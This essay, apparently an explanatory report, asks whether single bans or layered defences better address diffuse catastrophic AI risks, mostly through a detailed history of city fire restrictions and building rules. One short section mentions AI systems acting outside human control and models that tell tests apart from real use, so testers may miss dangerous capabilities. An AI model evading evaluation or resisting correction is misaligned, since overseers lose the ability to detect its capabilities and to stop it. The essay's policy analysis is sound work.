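# One control or many: single restrictions and layered defences against widely spread catastrophic risks from advanced AI

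## What is the choice between one control and several?

Rules for a dangerous technology can rest on one strict control or on several measures that back each other up. Which works better depends a good deal on how many places the danger can start from.

A quarry keeps its explosives in one locked building. A few people hold keys, and anyone who wants to misuse the explosives has to get through the door. A strong lock, a guard and a register of keyholders remove most of the danger.

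In a city of wooden houses before electric light, by contrast, every household burns candles or lamps and uses open fires for cooking and heating. Many keep a fire going overnight because lighting a new one is hard work. If the city has 20,000 hearths, all equally likely to cause a fire, and a watchman makes one of them perfectly safe, he removes one twenty-thousandth of the danger, and a fire from any of the others could still burn down the city.

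People who think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe disagree about whether the danger can be controlled at a single point. If it can, like explosives kept in a store with one door, the sensible policy is to find that point and guard it well, perhaps by banning certain systems or limiting who may have them. If the danger can arise in many places, like fire in a wooden city, a policy that relies on one control will fail, however well that control is enforced.

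### Sources, choke points and layers

A *source* is any person, organisation, system or object from which a harmful event can start. *No silver bullet*, Jason Crawford's 2026 essay for The Roots of Progress on the history of fire safety, gives some examples. People blamed a baker's shop for the Great Fire of London in 1666, a knocked-over candle for Copenhagen's fire in 1728 and an unattended fire in a shed for Pittsburgh's in 1845. The day before each fire, nobody could have picked out its source from the thousands of similar shops, candles or sheds. A *diffuse hazard* is a danger that can start from many separate sources, so guarding any one of them reduces the danger very little.

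Whether a material is a diffuse hazard depends on who holds it. If a quarry let every worker take a share of its explosives home, it would turn a guarded store into a diffuse hazard without increasing the total amount.

*Single-measure control* is a policy that relies on one restriction, such as a ban or an access limit, to keep a hazard acceptable. A city that bans candles after dark and also pays for a fire brigade does not fit this definition, because it does not rely on the ban alone. A single measure can be more effective than the watchman at his one hearth, because a ban applies, at least formally, to every hearth at once. It works to the extent that 20,000 households obey it every night.

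A restriction is much more likely to work where there is a *choke point*, a step that every route to the harm must pass through and that few actors control. The door of the explosives store is one. Every city fire needs air, but air is not a choke point because nobody controls it. The supply of candles would not be one even if a small guild controlled it, because a fire can also start from a hearth.

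A *layer* is a safeguard that can stop or limit the harm after other safeguards have failed. *Defence in depth* is the deliberate use of several layers so that no single failure leads to catastrophe. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that set out to collect possible layers against catastrophic AI failures, describes the layers as redundant, with each one reducing the chance of catastrophe.

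Redundancy is the most demanding part of that description, and a long list of safety measures may not achieve it. A safeguard counts as another layer only if it still works when the others have failed. A fire hose and the hydrant that feeds it are two inventions but one layer, since the hose is useless when the hydrant is dry. A reader who replied to Crawford's essay in The Roots of Progress newsletter similarly noted that hydrants only work if the nozzles suit the water pressure, and that this only matters if the crew arrives in time. The reader saw this interdependence as the source of resilience, but it also means that when one part fails, the others fail with it.

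Layers can act at different stages of a disaster:

- *Prevention* stops a harmful event from starting. Electric lamps replaced candles, and so removed flames that somebody could knock over.
- *Response* stops the event from growing. A crew with a steam pump puts out one burning house before the street catches.
- *Resilience* means surviving and recovering if the event grows anyway. Wide exits, with unlocked doors that open outwards, let a crowd leave a burning theatre alive.

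Crawford uses a coarser split, between prevention and "cure". The finer one helps because a city can be good at putting fires out and still lose everyone inside the building that burns. Measures are grouped by their effect on the event, not by when they were installed. A brick wall between two houses may stand for decades before any fire, but it belongs under response because it keeps a fire that has already started from reaching the neighbours.

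### Three AI risks and where they could start

An AI risk is catastrophic if the harm could overwhelm the ordinary means of coping with it, such as hospitals, courts, insurers and emergency services. Many thousands of deaths would qualify, as would the collapse of services on which a whole country depends, though any exact threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The term refers to the size of the harm, not its likelihood. Countries can recover from some catastrophes, but others, such as human extinction, would be permanent.

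Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cover three candidates in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research synthesis with more than 100 expert contributors.

In an *AI-assisted biological attack*, somebody uses an AI model to help make or release a dangerous pathogen. The possible sources include states with weapons programmes, organised groups, trained biologists acting alone, and novices whose ignorance used to stop them. Novices would make the number of possible sources large. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing beforehand could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. This is much weaker than a finding that the models do help, but it is reason enough to count novices among the sources.

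In an *AI-assisted cyberattack*, attackers use AI tools to find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. In the catastrophic version, they bring down something like a power grid. Such an attack could come from criminal gangs, state agencies and the groups that work for them, lone hackers or disgruntled employees. The evidence is firmer here, because AI companies' own security analyses indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. The analyses do not show that any of these attackers could take down a grid.

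*AI systems acting outside human control* do not require an attacker. A system pursues something its operators did not intend, and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues therefore classify loss of control as a malfunction rather than malicious use. The sources of this risk are the developers who train such systems, the firms and individuals who use them, and each running copy. The systems are also hard to inspect. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers may miss a dangerous capability before release.

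Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, and any of them could be a source of harm. Nearly all of them are harmless, just as nearly all candles burned down without starting a fire, but in both cases nobody can reliably identify the exceptions beforehand.

Counting developers gives a very different picture. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated documents on how they plan to manage the risks of their increasingly capable models. If that is a fair guide, only a dozen or two organisations may train *frontier models*, the most capable models at a given time. This is much closer to the example of the explosives store, because the hazard is held in a few places. That changes when a developer releases a capable *open-weight model*, a model whose trained parameters are published, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run or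 modify it.

Whether AI is a diffuse hazard probably depends on which of the three risks one means, and on whether the harm requires a frontier model or could come from an older one that thousands of people already have.

### How the fire comparison entered the AI debate

Crawford heads the Roots of Progress Institute, a nonprofit that promotes technological and economic progress. He first told the story of fire safety in a private talk. Because the audience responded strongly, he wrote it up as an essay and published it on his blog, The Roots of Progress, on 23 January 2026.

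He argues that the great city fires ended through many measures together, from pumps and alarms to building codes, and not through any single one. From this he infers that people should expect the same pattern with AI and biotechnology. "Safety will be created gradually, incrementally, through multiple layers of defense", he writes, and by combining a wide range of products, systems, techniques and norms.

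Crawford does see some value in restrictions. He credits reducing open flames, among other measures, and in *Draft for comment*, an earlier sketch of a philosophy of safety, he accepted bans on research if they were narrow or temporary. His example of a narrow ban was one on certain experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous. But he doubts that preventing ignition is enough on its own. He likens relying on it to setting up a row of dominoes and then trying hard to make sure that nobody tips the first.

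In the essay, Crawford argues mainly against people in AI safety who dismiss any proposal that would not hold against the most powerful AI imaginable, rather than against people who want bans. One can agree with him that partial measures are worth having and still believe that one particular restriction would provide most of the protection. The claim that we should not rely on one restriction therefore needs further evidence, and Crawford offers the fire record.

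Crawford also concedes that there is "a good rationale" for the all-or-nothing attitude, because people talk themselves into hope and let half-measures lull them into a false sense of security. He adds that vulnerabilities often stay invisible until a disaster reveals them, and that the disaster may be too catastrophic to risk. He nevertheless calls all-or-nothing thinking about AI safety "counterproductive" and wants people to embrace every idea that adds even a little security.

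The concession matters more than his few lines on it suggest. If half-measures create false confidence, "every idea" is too generous, because a measure that adds a little protection and a lot of complacency can leave people worse off. The point about mistakes too disastrous to learn from threatens the comparison itself, because nobody gets to try again once everyone is dead, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said in a TED talk.

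Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) made the case for layered AI safety a year before Crawford's essay. It predicted that safety would take defence in depth, or the "Swiss cheese" approach, along with a lot of work on safety infrastructure both before and after deployment. The single solution it argued against was different from the one Crawford addresses. It was the hope that an AI scientist will one day find one brilliant idea that makes AI safe. The name "Swiss cheese" comes from a picture of stacked slices with holes in them, where an accident gets through only if the holes line up.

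OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* also compares safety standards shared among the leading AI developers to building codes and fire standards. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* describes fire-resistant materials, hydrants, professional fire departments and building codes accumulating layer by layer, which is almost the same story as Crawford's. OpenAI has taken a similarly layered approach to policy, calling for mandatory national safety requirements while backing state bills and industry standards.

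A company that sells AI has an obvious interest in a history where a dangerous technology stays in every home and safety measures develop around it. Crawford, an advocate of progress, leans the same way, although another of his essays on The Roots of Progress urges fellow optimists to acknowledge the risks of AI and plan solutions to them. These leanings don't make the comparison wrong, but they are a reason to check the history before basing policy on it.

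Three questions remain. Can a single restriction work against a diffuse hazard, and if so, under what conditions? What does the history of city fires show about attempts to restrict flames and about the measures that ended the fires? And if several layers are needed, how should we plan them, given that each takes resources and that several partial measures failing together protect no better than one?

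## What happened when cities tried to stop fires by restricting flames?

City governments restricted the use of fire for centuries before they had good pumps. Their rules seem to have lasted longer when they changed where, when or how people kept a flame than when they tried to take away a flame people wanted. It is much harder to say how many fires either kind of rule prevented, because few towns counted the small fires that the rules were most likely to stop.

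### Covering the fire at night

The word *curfew* comes from the Old French *couvre-feu*, "cover the fire". In many medieval towns a bell rang in the evening, often at eight or nine o'clock, as a signal for householders to make their hearths safe for the night. They raked the embers together and buried them in ash, and some put a pottery or metal lid over the heap. Covered embers threw few sparks but could stay hot until morning, when somebody could blow them back into flame.

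This was a modest demand. Making people put out their fires and light new ones each morning would have been a much greater burden, and might even have been more dangerous, because people carrying hot coals home from a neighbour's hearth could also start fires.

The curfew was also hard to check. A watchman in the street could see a candle in a window, but not whether enough ash covered a hearth at the back of the house. The rule must have relied mostly on people's own wish to avoid a house fire while they slept.

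Later English writers blamed the curfew on William the Conqueror, and some supposed he wanted to stop his new subjects from plotting after dark. There is little evidence for this. The twelfth-century chronicler William of Malmesbury records that Henry I brought back the use of lamps at night, but he is describing the royal court, not ordinary people's hearths.

Curfew was named after the covering of fires, but by the thirteenth century London's curfew had a good deal to do with crime. The city's statutes of 1285 forbade people to wander the streets with weapons after the bell at St Martin's-le-Grand, and ordered taverns to close. Great men and others of good reputation could still go out, but they had to carry a lit lantern.

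London burned badly in 1212 all the same. The ordinances that followed required bakers and brewers, who needed large fires and often worked at night, to burn wood instead of reeds, straw or stubble, which flare up and throw off burning scraps. Bakers could keep their ovens but not use the most dangerous fuel. The same ordinances also regulated buildings, so nobody can tell from London's later history what the fuel rule achieved by itself.

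Thomas Farriner, the baker in whose house the Great Fire of 1666 began, told investigators that he had gone through the rooms after midnight and raked the one fire still alight into embers. If that was true, the house burned even though he had done roughly what the curfew required. He may have been lying, but then nobody could have discovered the lapse in time to prevent the fire.

### Istanbul's ban on tobacco and coffeehouses

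In 1633 a fire destroyed a large part of Istanbul. Sultan Murad IV closed the coffeehouses and banned tobacco, and smokers risked execution.

The sultan's ban on smoking and coffee made some sense as fire safety. Smokers carry lit pipes about and may drop them when they fall asleep, and a coffeehouse needs a fire to make the coffee. But the fire of 1633 is usually said to have started on the waterfront, where workmen were caulking a ship, which involves heating pitch to seal the seams of the hull. The ban did not cover caulking, which a port could hardly do without.

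Politics probably explains much of Murad's choice to close the coffeehouses. He had taken power into his own hands only the year before, after a series of soldiers' revolts, and soldiers and townsmen met in coffeehouses and complained about the government. Closing them was useful to him whether or not it prevented fires. His concern about fire may still have been sincere, but when a safety measure also benefits a ruler in other ways, it is difficult for anyone, including the ruler, to judge the measure on its merits.

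The best account of what followed comes from *The Balance of Truth* (1656) by Katib Chelebi, an Ottoman scholar who had served as an army clerk. He agreed that outbreaks of fire had prompted the ban. He wrote that people wanted to smoke more as the punishments became harsher. Soldiers hid short pipes in their sleeves and pockets and found chances to smoke even while others were being executed for it. In the Istanbul barracks they smoked in the latrines. He thought smokers still outnumbered non-smokers at the height of the repression.

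He had no way of counting them, and a moralist's remark that people desire what is forbidden can't replace a count. The hidden pipes are more informative. A man smoking alone in an outbuilding has nobody to notice a dropped ember, as somebody might in a coffeehouse, and he has a strong reason to put the pipe away in a hurry. The ban could therefore have reduced the number of pipes while making each remaining one more dangerous. Nobody recorded enough to show which effect was larger.

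Enforcement weakened after Murad died in 1640. The authorities alternately banned and allowed smoking until the empire's chief religious official ruled it permissible, and the state later taxed tobacco. An even larger fire burned Istanbul in 1660. The ban had lapsed by then, so this fire doesn't show that it failed, but the ban had left behind nothing that could have stopped the fire.

The death penalty did not end smoking in Istanbul, even though smoking was a luxury, unlike the wood fires people needed for cooking and warmth. A pipe is easy to hide, which may have mattered as much as how badly people wanted to smoke.

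### Summer stoves in Moscow and noodle sellers in Edo

In 1649, Moscow's government imposed a more limited restriction, forbidding people to heat their bathhouses or the stoves in their houses during the summer, when a wooden city is driest and people can do without heating. They still had to cook and bake bread, so the government required them to use ovens in gardens and on open ground, away from buildings. It made exceptions for households with somebody ill or a woman in childbirth.

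This rule was much better than Murad's because it moved a necessary flame to a safer place, in the season when the move inconvenienced people least. It was also easier to enforce, because the whole street could see the smoke from a stove in use. Officials with patrols checked for violations, and in some provincial towns they put seals on the stoves.

The rule still burdened households. When it rained, a household might light the indoor stove rather than cook outside, and hope that the patrol was elsewhere. Moscow had seen both a major uprising and a serious fire in 1648. The officials who looked for lit stoves were also to look for robbery, illegal drinking and tobacco, so a householder who let them in to check for fire was also letting in the police.

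Fires continued in Moscow, and popular memory blamed the great fire of 1737 on a penny candle lit in front of an icon. The story may not be accurate, but it illustrates a real gap. Rules about stoves didn't cover candles, and few governments would have wanted to forbid candles in front of icons.

Edo, now called Tokyo, lost perhaps 100,000 people in the fire of 1657. In 1686 its government forbade sellers of noodles and other hot food to carry fire around the streets. Many labourers bought from these sellers because they wanted something hot after work and lived in rented rooms with little space to cook. A stall could serve many people from one charcoal stove. Without it, some of them would presumably have lit fires at home.

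Night noodle sellers, with their stoves and lanterns, remained familiar figures in Edo's prints and comic stories long after the rule was issued, which suggests that people disobeyed it. The government also issued similar orders more than once, but this is weaker evidence because governments also repeat rules that most people follow. The rule restricted people who were poor and easy to spot, while larger fires burned in the kitchens of lords' mansions, which city officials could not easily enter to inspect. Edo came to rely on watchtowers and organised fire companies.

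| Restriction | Why people needed or wanted the flame | What they could still do | Ease of hiding a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening curfew | Warmth, and a live fire in the morning | Keep embers under ash | High for a hearth, lower for a lit window |
| Istanbul, 1633 | Smoking, coffee and company | Nothing, for tobacco | High |
| Moscow, 1649 | Baking, cooking and washing | Cook outdoors in summer | Low, because of the smoke |
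| Edo, 1686 | Hot food for people with poor kitchens | Eat cold food or cook at home | Low in a busy street, higher in a back lane |

The table suggests that, when judging a proposed restriction, it matters more what people will do instead and whether anyone can see them doing it than how severe the punishment is. Istanbul had the harshest penalty and probably the most determined evasion. But these are only four cases, and they differ in many other ways.

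### What the records leave out

Big fires followed nearly all restrictions on flames, but this doesn't show that the restrictions were ineffective. Chroniclers could describe a fire that burned a city, but they had nothing to record when a rule prevented one.

*Towards a fire history of European cities* (2018) uses samples of recorded fires from four cities, including 412 in Paris between 1563 and 1847, or about three every two years. It notes that most major fires are well documented but that a wider search would find many more small ones.

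Paris had many more fires than the sample contains. Garrioch's *Fires and Firefighting in 18th and Early 19th-Century Paris* reports that the city's fire service answered 5,185 calls in the first decade of the nineteenth century. Most were for chimney fires, which were dangerous only if the heat reached nearby woodwork or the chimney collapsed. Excluding these leaves 798 fires in ten years, nearly twice as many as the sample contains for almost three centuries. If a restriction had prevented half of the small fires in some earlier decade, a historian working from the surviving accounts would be unlikely to notice.

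Large fires are better recorded but too rare to show whether a curfew worked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a town without a curfew suffers a great fire once every fifty years on average, and that a curfew would halve the rate. Over two centuries, the town would average four great fires without the curfew and two with it. If the fires occur independently of each other, the town with the curfew still has about one chance in seven of suffering four or more, in which case a very effective rule would look useless in the town's chronicle.

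Counts of calls to firemen are also poor evidence of whether rules about candles or hearths worked. The Paris firemen answered 107 calls in 1723 and 98 in 1724, but an average of more than 500 a year in the first decade of the nineteenth century. Population growth, from roughly 450,000 to 714,000 by 1817, explains only a small part of the increase. Garrioch thinks that reporting had become more consistent, and that early in the eighteenth century many people fought fires themselves and never sent for the firemen. He considers the figures too scarce and unreliable to establish how effective the service was.

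The effect of restricting flames is hard to measure because other influences on fire danger changed at the same time. *Towards a fire history of European cities* argues that this danger depended on how people used flame every day, as well as on building materials, climate, trade and consumer demand. If a city bans one use of fire in the same decade as its people take up several new ones, the number of fires may rise even though the ban is working. Nobody can separate the two effects without a similar city that had no ban, and such cities are hard to find.

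Some of the errors make restrictions look more effective than they were. Governments tended to pass these rules just after an unusually bad fire, when the following years were likely to be quieter anyway. Recently burned districts also have less left to burn. An official who compared the ten years before a ban with the ten years after it could easily have credited the ban with both effects.

Great fires continued in London, Istanbul, Moscow and Edo despite restrictions on flames, and there is good testimony that people in Istanbul hid what they were doing. It is unknown whether the curfew or the summer stove rule made fires somewhat rarer. Such a reduction could have been worthwhile, and even a large one might have left no trace in the record.

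### The case for the curfew and the watch

There are decent reasons to think the curfew helped. A fire that starts while everyone is asleep has time to grow, and the hearth was the one flame that nearly every household left unattended for hours. Covering it took a few minutes and cost almost nothing. People had good reason to do it for their own safety, and the bell reminded them. It would be surprising if this habit prevented no fires, though some households would surely have banked their fires without a bell.

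A curfew could also make a watchman's job easier. If most windows were dark by nine, he would notice a lit one and could knock to check for a forgotten candle or the beginning of a fire. He wouldn't need to know in advance which houses were dangerous. On this view, much of the curfew's benefit came from making exceptions visible to a watchman who could act on them.

The evidence for watches is better than the evidence for curfews. Garrioch finds that in eighteenth-century Paris the city watch often summoned the firemen. When the stalls of the Saint-Germain fair caught fire at three in the morning in 1762, the night watch called the firemen before it alerted the police official. The fair burned, but the firemen kept the flames from the surrounding buildings. At large fires the watch also held back crowds, who got in the way and sometimes stole rescued property. When there were too few volunteers,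 the watch forced passers-by to work the pumps.

The response to the fire at the Hôtel-Dieu, the city's central hospital, was less successful. The fire began in a basement in December 1772 and broke through into the infirmary at about two in the morning. Somebody outside saw the flames and sent for the firemen, who had to break down reinforced doors because nobody could find the matron with the key. All the buildings on one side of the river were lost. The observer's alarm helped, but he could see the fire only once it had grown large.

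In these cases the watch spotted fires that had already started and brought help, so it was a form of response rather than a restriction on using fire. The cases are good evidence for fire watches but rather poor evidence for flame bans, although the two often operated together and a chronicler might well have credited the curfew for what the watchman did.

Bans and watches can also work against each other. Garrioch describes a rumour in Paris that the fire service made victims pay heavily, which seems to have discouraged some people from calling it. A report to the revolutionary parliament claimed that fear of needless damage by the firemen had the same effect. Neither of these involved a ban, but if an expected bill could make people hesitate, a householder whose forbidden stove had set fire to the wall would have had a stronger reason to try to put it out quietly himself. Garrioch considers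 reaching a fire quickly even more important than the improvements in training and equipment. A city that punishes flames severely may have fewer fires but learn about each one later, and when fire can spread from house to house, the delay could do more damage than the ban prevents. It would make sense for a city to punish people more heavily for hiding a fire than for starting one and raising the alarm.

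## What ended the great city fires?

By the end of the nineteenth century, a fire that began in an English house usually burned little beyond that house. American cities took longer to reach this point, and Baltimore lost much of its business district as late as 1904. Crawford, in The Roots of Progress, attributes the decline of city fires to five groups of improvements working together.

Firefighters got better equipment. The hose, introduced in the late 1600s, let them put water on the base of a fire instead of spraying the outside of the building, and steam engines later pumped far more water than people could by hand. Cities replaced rowdy volunteers with trained crews. The telegraph and telephone carried an alarm faster than a running watchman. Electric light and heating removed many open flames, although shoddy wiring made fires more likely until insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories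 to test electrical products. Builders switched from wood to brick, stone and concrete. After disasters such as the Triangle Shirtwaist factory fire of 1911 in New York, building codes required usable exits.

Crawford doesn't estimate how much each improvement contributed, and his list combines improvements that stopped fires from spreading from street to street with those that made people less likely to die in the building that burned. Better exits saved lives but can't have kept a fire from crossing a street. Other improvements came too late to have started the decline, at least in England, where big fires seem to have become rarer from about 1760. London's firemen began to use steam pumps about a century later, and electric lighting came after that. Both may have helped to complete the decline.

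### The case for brick and tile

The main rival to Crawford's account is that cities stopped burning down because people stopped building them out of fuel.

Much of the evidence comes from a gazetteer of English fires between 1500 and 1900, which the historians Eric Jones, Stephen Porter and Michael Turner published in 1984. They counted a fire as major if it destroyed ten or more houses. Ewen reports in *The Problem of Fire in Nineteenth Century British Cities* that they found more than 500 such fires in provincial towns before 1800, with a dramatic fall after 1760. They found 99 more in the nineteenth century, about 82 before 1850 and only about 17 in the second half of the century, when English towns were larger than ever.

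The earlier totals are less certain. Morgan's *The representation and experience of English urban fire disasters, c.1580–1640* cites 172 fires between 1500 and 1750 from the same gazetteer. If both historians were counting the same thing, more than 300 major fires must have occurred between 1750 and 1800, when the decline is supposed to have begun. They are presumably using different parts of the gazetteer. This discrepancy doesn't affect the decline within the nineteenth century.

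Frost and Jones, writing in 1989, used the term "fire gap" to describe how the urban population rose while the number of fires fell. They argued that this happened because owners built and rebuilt in less flammable materials and because houses stood on larger plots, so flames and sparks had further to travel. In their view, people could afford both changes because incomes were rising, and town planning played little part.

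Simple arithmetic shows why materials and spacing could have had such a large effect. Suppose that each burning house sets fire to *R* others on average. If *R* is below 1, a fire that starts in one house destroys 1/(1 − *R*) houses on average, including the first. That is ten houses when *R* is 0.9 and two when *R* is 0.5. Preventing half of all fires from starting would halve the losses, but lowering *R* from 0.9 to 0.5 would cut them by four-fifths. If *R* is above 1, some fires will keep growing until they reach a river, they run out of houses or the weather changes. The numbers are invented, and real fires don't spread this evenly, but a city can have thousands of small fires a year and no great ones if it keeps *R* low enough.

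The distribution of large fires across Europe also suggests that building in brick, stone and tile helped prevent them. Garrioch's *Large Fires and Climatic Variability in Urban Europe, 1500–1800* identified 574 peacetime fires that each burned at least 100 houses, in 417 towns. Few were in Mediterranean western Europe, where timber was scarce and most towns had stone walls and tiled roofs by the sixteenth century. The Low Countries turned to brick early and also had few large fires, although in Amsterdam canal water and well-trained firefighters may also have helped.

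### More fires, but smaller ones

The gazetteer has serious gaps. Ewen reports that Robin Pearson, a historian of fire insurance, criticised it for omitting many destructive village fires and excluding fires in single buildings. Jones, Porter and Turner admitted that it was probably biased towards London and the south-west, where they were doing their research. They missed, for example, a great fire in Liverpool's Goree warehouses in 1803.

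The missing single-building fires matter most because they became more common and killed more people while fires that burned many houses became rarer. They could also be very expensive. London's Tooley Street fire of 1861 destroyed more than £2 million of warehouse property and killed the head of the city's fire service, but it would barely show up in a count of burned houses.

Ewen reports that Glasgow's fire brigade recorded an average of 265 fires a year between 1855 and 1870 and 538 a year between 1885 and 1900. Population growth doesn't explain all of the increase, since the yearly rate rose from about 7 fires per 10,000 people in 1855–65 to nearly 10 in 1895–1905. The city chamberlain blamed more manufacturing, crowded workshops and the universal use of gas. Better reporting may also explain some of the increase, as it does in Paris. But the brigade classed between a third and a half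 of the fires as "trifling", meaning that firemen could put them out with buckets.

These figures suggest that Victorian cities did not become safe by reducing open flames. Fires were starting at least as often as before, and probably more often, but they no longer destroyed whole districts. The main candidates for what made the difference are therefore construction and firefighting, which limit the damage after a fire starts.

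### London burned more often after 1666

London restricted thatch long before the Great Fire of 1666. Ordinances issued after the fire of 1212 forbade new roofs of reed, rush or straw and required people with reed roofs to plaster them. London Museum's *Three myths about the Great Fire of London* lists as a myth the belief that the 1666 fire spread across thatched roofs. Garrioch (2016), in *1666 and London's Fire History*, finds that the city had no really large fires in the four centuries before 1666. A mostly effective restriction on thatch could explain that record, but so could several other things, including a smaller city with less in its warehouses.

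The London fire of 1666 depended on several conditions. *London's Great Fire and its Aftermath* (Porter, 2016) attributes it to a dry summer, an accident at a bakery and a gale. Witnesses thought it became disastrous only when it reached the riverside warehouses, which held tar, pitch, hemp, resin and flax. *Facing up to catastrophe* (Archer) reports that the fire destroyed 13,200 houses and made 70,000 to 80,000 people homeless.

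Parliament's rebuilding rules of 1667 required outer walls of brick or stone, fixed the thickness of walls and limited houses to a few standard heights. Landlords and tenants could have argued for years over who should pay for this. According to an article from the University of Oxford, Parliament set up a special Fire Court to divide the costs between them, and the court worked quickly because appeals could go only to a larger group of its own judges. Without the court, many owners might have left their plots empty or built whatever was cheapest.

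Yet London had fifty or more large fires over the next 200 years, by Garrioch's count. These fires are weaker evidence against brick than they first appear, because the rules of 1667 covered the City of London but not the riverside suburbs to the east, where builders kept putting up cheap timber houses for sailors and dock workers. Of the sixteen London fires between 1666 and 1800 that burned more than 100 houses, thirteen were in port areas, and none came close to the scale of 1666. One at Wapping in 1682 destroyed over a thousand buildings in a very wet year, with the help of a strong wind.

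Garrioch thinks the growth of maritime trade created a danger that older forms of fire control couldn't handle. Rules about walls didn't limit what merchants kept behind them, and London's merchants were storing more and more pitch, spirits and saltpetre. Hamburg had the same problem with warehouses full of sugar and rum.

Weather may also explain part of the decline. Garrioch's European survey lists 105 large fires in the sixteenth century, 241 in the seventeenth and 228 in the eighteenth. The worst years were mostly hot and dry, even though the seventeenth century was cold overall. Such hot, dry spells became less frequent after about 1750, close to when English fires began to decline, so some of the credit that historians give to brick may belong to the weather. Weather can't account for the whole decline, because fires of this size continued on the Continent until the 1840s. Some years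 also didn't fit the pattern. Five large fires broke out in central Europe in 1628, which was mostly cold and wet there, and very few broke out in the warm, dry summer of 1747.

Population growth explains the increase in large fires less well than one might expect. Large fires increased most in the seventeenth century, when Europe's towns grew more slowly than in the centuries before and after. Growth could still add to the danger where it led people to build cheap timber housing, as it did in Stockholm.

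The strongest objection to crediting brick and wide streets alone comes from Hankou, a Chinese river port that is now part of Wuhan. Courtney (2018), in *The Tinderbox City*, describes how spacious boulevards replaced many of its cramped alleys in the early twentieth century, but catastrophic fires continued. Merchants were bringing in kerosene, petrol and friction matches faster than reformers could make the city safer. Wars and revolutions repeatedly interrupted the reforms, so Hankou is not a clean test of what boulevards can do, but it does show that rebuilding can fail to keep up with a growing hazard.

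Courtney also doubts that people in Hankou built in timber and reed simply because they were careless or poor. The rivers flooded, and a family could cheaply replace a timber house or carry a reed hut to higher ground. In Manila, Spanish stone houses resisted fire but could crush the people inside during an earthquake. An inspector concerned only with fire would have recommended stone in both cities.

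### Why Paris escaped

Paris is the best evidence for Crawford's view that safety came from many things at once. Like other cities, it was crowded, used a lot of wood and depended on open flames. Between 1600 and 1700 it grew far faster than most European cities, yet it had only one fire that burned around 100 houses.

In *Why didn't Paris burn in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries?* (2019), Garrioch gives a combination of reasons. The climate made bad fires less likely and kept water plentiful. The local geology supplied fire-resistant building materials, and Parisians covered their walls with plaster, which slows fire. The city had few large stores of highly flammable goods, and its authorities moved dangerous industries to the outskirts. Officials who might have quarrelled over their powers mostly cooperated.

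Firefighting also improved, well before steam power. When houses burned near the central market in 1706, the authorities had to knock down the neighbouring buildings to contain the fire. They did the same in 1718 on the Petit-Pont, a bridge lined with houses, where about twenty houses burned despite the new hand pumps. Garrioch finds no evidence that anyone deliberately demolished houses ahead of the flames in later fires. By the 1730s firemen were saving the upper floors of houses whose lower floors had burned.

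The city paid for much of this progress. It employed 32 firemen in 1716 and 221 by 1789, and over roughly the same period it went from 16 pumps to 50 and from 8 fire posts to 25. Neighbours still did much of the work. They passed buckets, pumped, and dammed the street gutters with sand and mud to collect water for the pumps.

The firemen's contribution is hard to separate from that of the plaster. A hand pump could handle a small fire but not a very large one, so the firemen depended on plastered walls to keep fires small until they arrived. The walls couldn't hold back an established fire for long, because the extra heat could penetrate the plaster and strong draughts carried sparks over it.

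Other cities had some of the same measures and less success. Vienna introduced a night watch and fire-spotters in church towers and avoided large fires after a terrible one in 1627, while Stockholm, whose suburbs were mainly timber, had similar lookouts but burned repeatedly. A comparison of two cities is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that lookouts are most useful where buildings burn slowly enough for people to act on the warning.

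Brick, stone, plaster and wider spacing probably did more than any other kind of measure to stop fires from spreading through cities. They were not enough to protect a port full of pitch or a timber suburb just outside the area the rules covered. They also did much less to help people inside a burning building.

### How Glasgow and Chicago came to restrict builders

Owners needed pressure to put up fire-resistant buildings, useful as they were, because an owner who paid for a brick house also protected his neighbours, while his own house remained in danger from theirs. Rents also weakened the incentive to build well. In Boston before its great fire of 1872, an expensive new building might not earn much extra rent if the surrounding buildings were in disrepair, and owners couldn't coordinate to rebuild together (American Economic Association, 2017).

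Even a modest rule could take a long time to pass, as it did in Glasgow. Builders there often laid hearthstones directly on wooden joists and fitted timber close to chimneys. An 1877 calculation attributed about 58 per cent of the city's house fires to defective vents and fireplaces. In 1879 the city sought stronger building regulations, but a group of landlords, architects and lawyers who objected to the cost defeated them.

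The insurers then supplied much of the pressure. Their local association ran a salvage corps, which rescued goods from burning buildings. In 1886 its superintendent, Edwin Goodchild, wrote a report on dangerous construction that was almost identical to his report of 1875, because so little had changed. He calculated that badly built hearths, fireplaces and vents had caused 27.8 per cent of Glasgow's fires between 1874 and 1884, compared with 9.7 per cent in London and 12.3 per cent in Liverpool, both of which regulated builders more strictly. Goodchild was campaigning for new rules, and the cities may have classified causes differently, but the gap is large.

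William Paterson, who became head of Glasgow's fire brigade in 1884, joined the campaign. A series of disastrous warehouse fires between 1886 and 1889 persuaded the city authorities, and the Glasgow Building Regulations Act followed in 1892, after thirteen years of argument. It required builders to keep timber joists at least four and a half inches from a chimney opening, half the distance that England's model by-laws had recommended in 1877. London adopted twelve inches in 1894.

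After the Chicago fire of October 1871, Joseph Medill won the mayoralty on a "fireproof" ticket and proposed to ban new wooden buildings throughout the city. Many working-class families, including many German immigrants on the North Side, owned a plot of land and could afford to build a wooden cottage on it but not a brick one, so the ban could mean losing their homes a second time. In January 1872 a crowd of them marched on the city council, which then passed a weaker ordinance that left many residential districts outside the "fire limits", the area where the ban applied.

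After another fire destroyed about 800 buildings in Chicago in July 1874, the council extended the fire limits to the whole city. The national insurers' board also wanted a better fire department and water supply, and it urged insurers to stop doing business in Chicago until the city made these improvements. Merchants could not easily borrow against uninsured stock, so the city's business leaders took the threat seriously.

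The marchers were right that brick was expensive, but they misjudged the danger of fire, or were at least unlucky. If the city had helped poorer owners pay for brick, it might have become safer and won their consent sooner. Courtney cites the historian Christine Meisner Rosen's conclusion that Chicago, Boston and Baltimore all adapted much more slowly than they needed to.

Insurers succeeded where fire chiefs had struggled because they had money at stake in every building they covered and could set premiums or withdraw cover according to the risk. In 1842, after heavy losses, they raised premiums on Liverpool's warehouses and their contents by 83 per cent. But their interest was in insured property, so a family with an uninsured cottage had little reason to expect their protection.

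### Why a wall is easier to regulate than a candle

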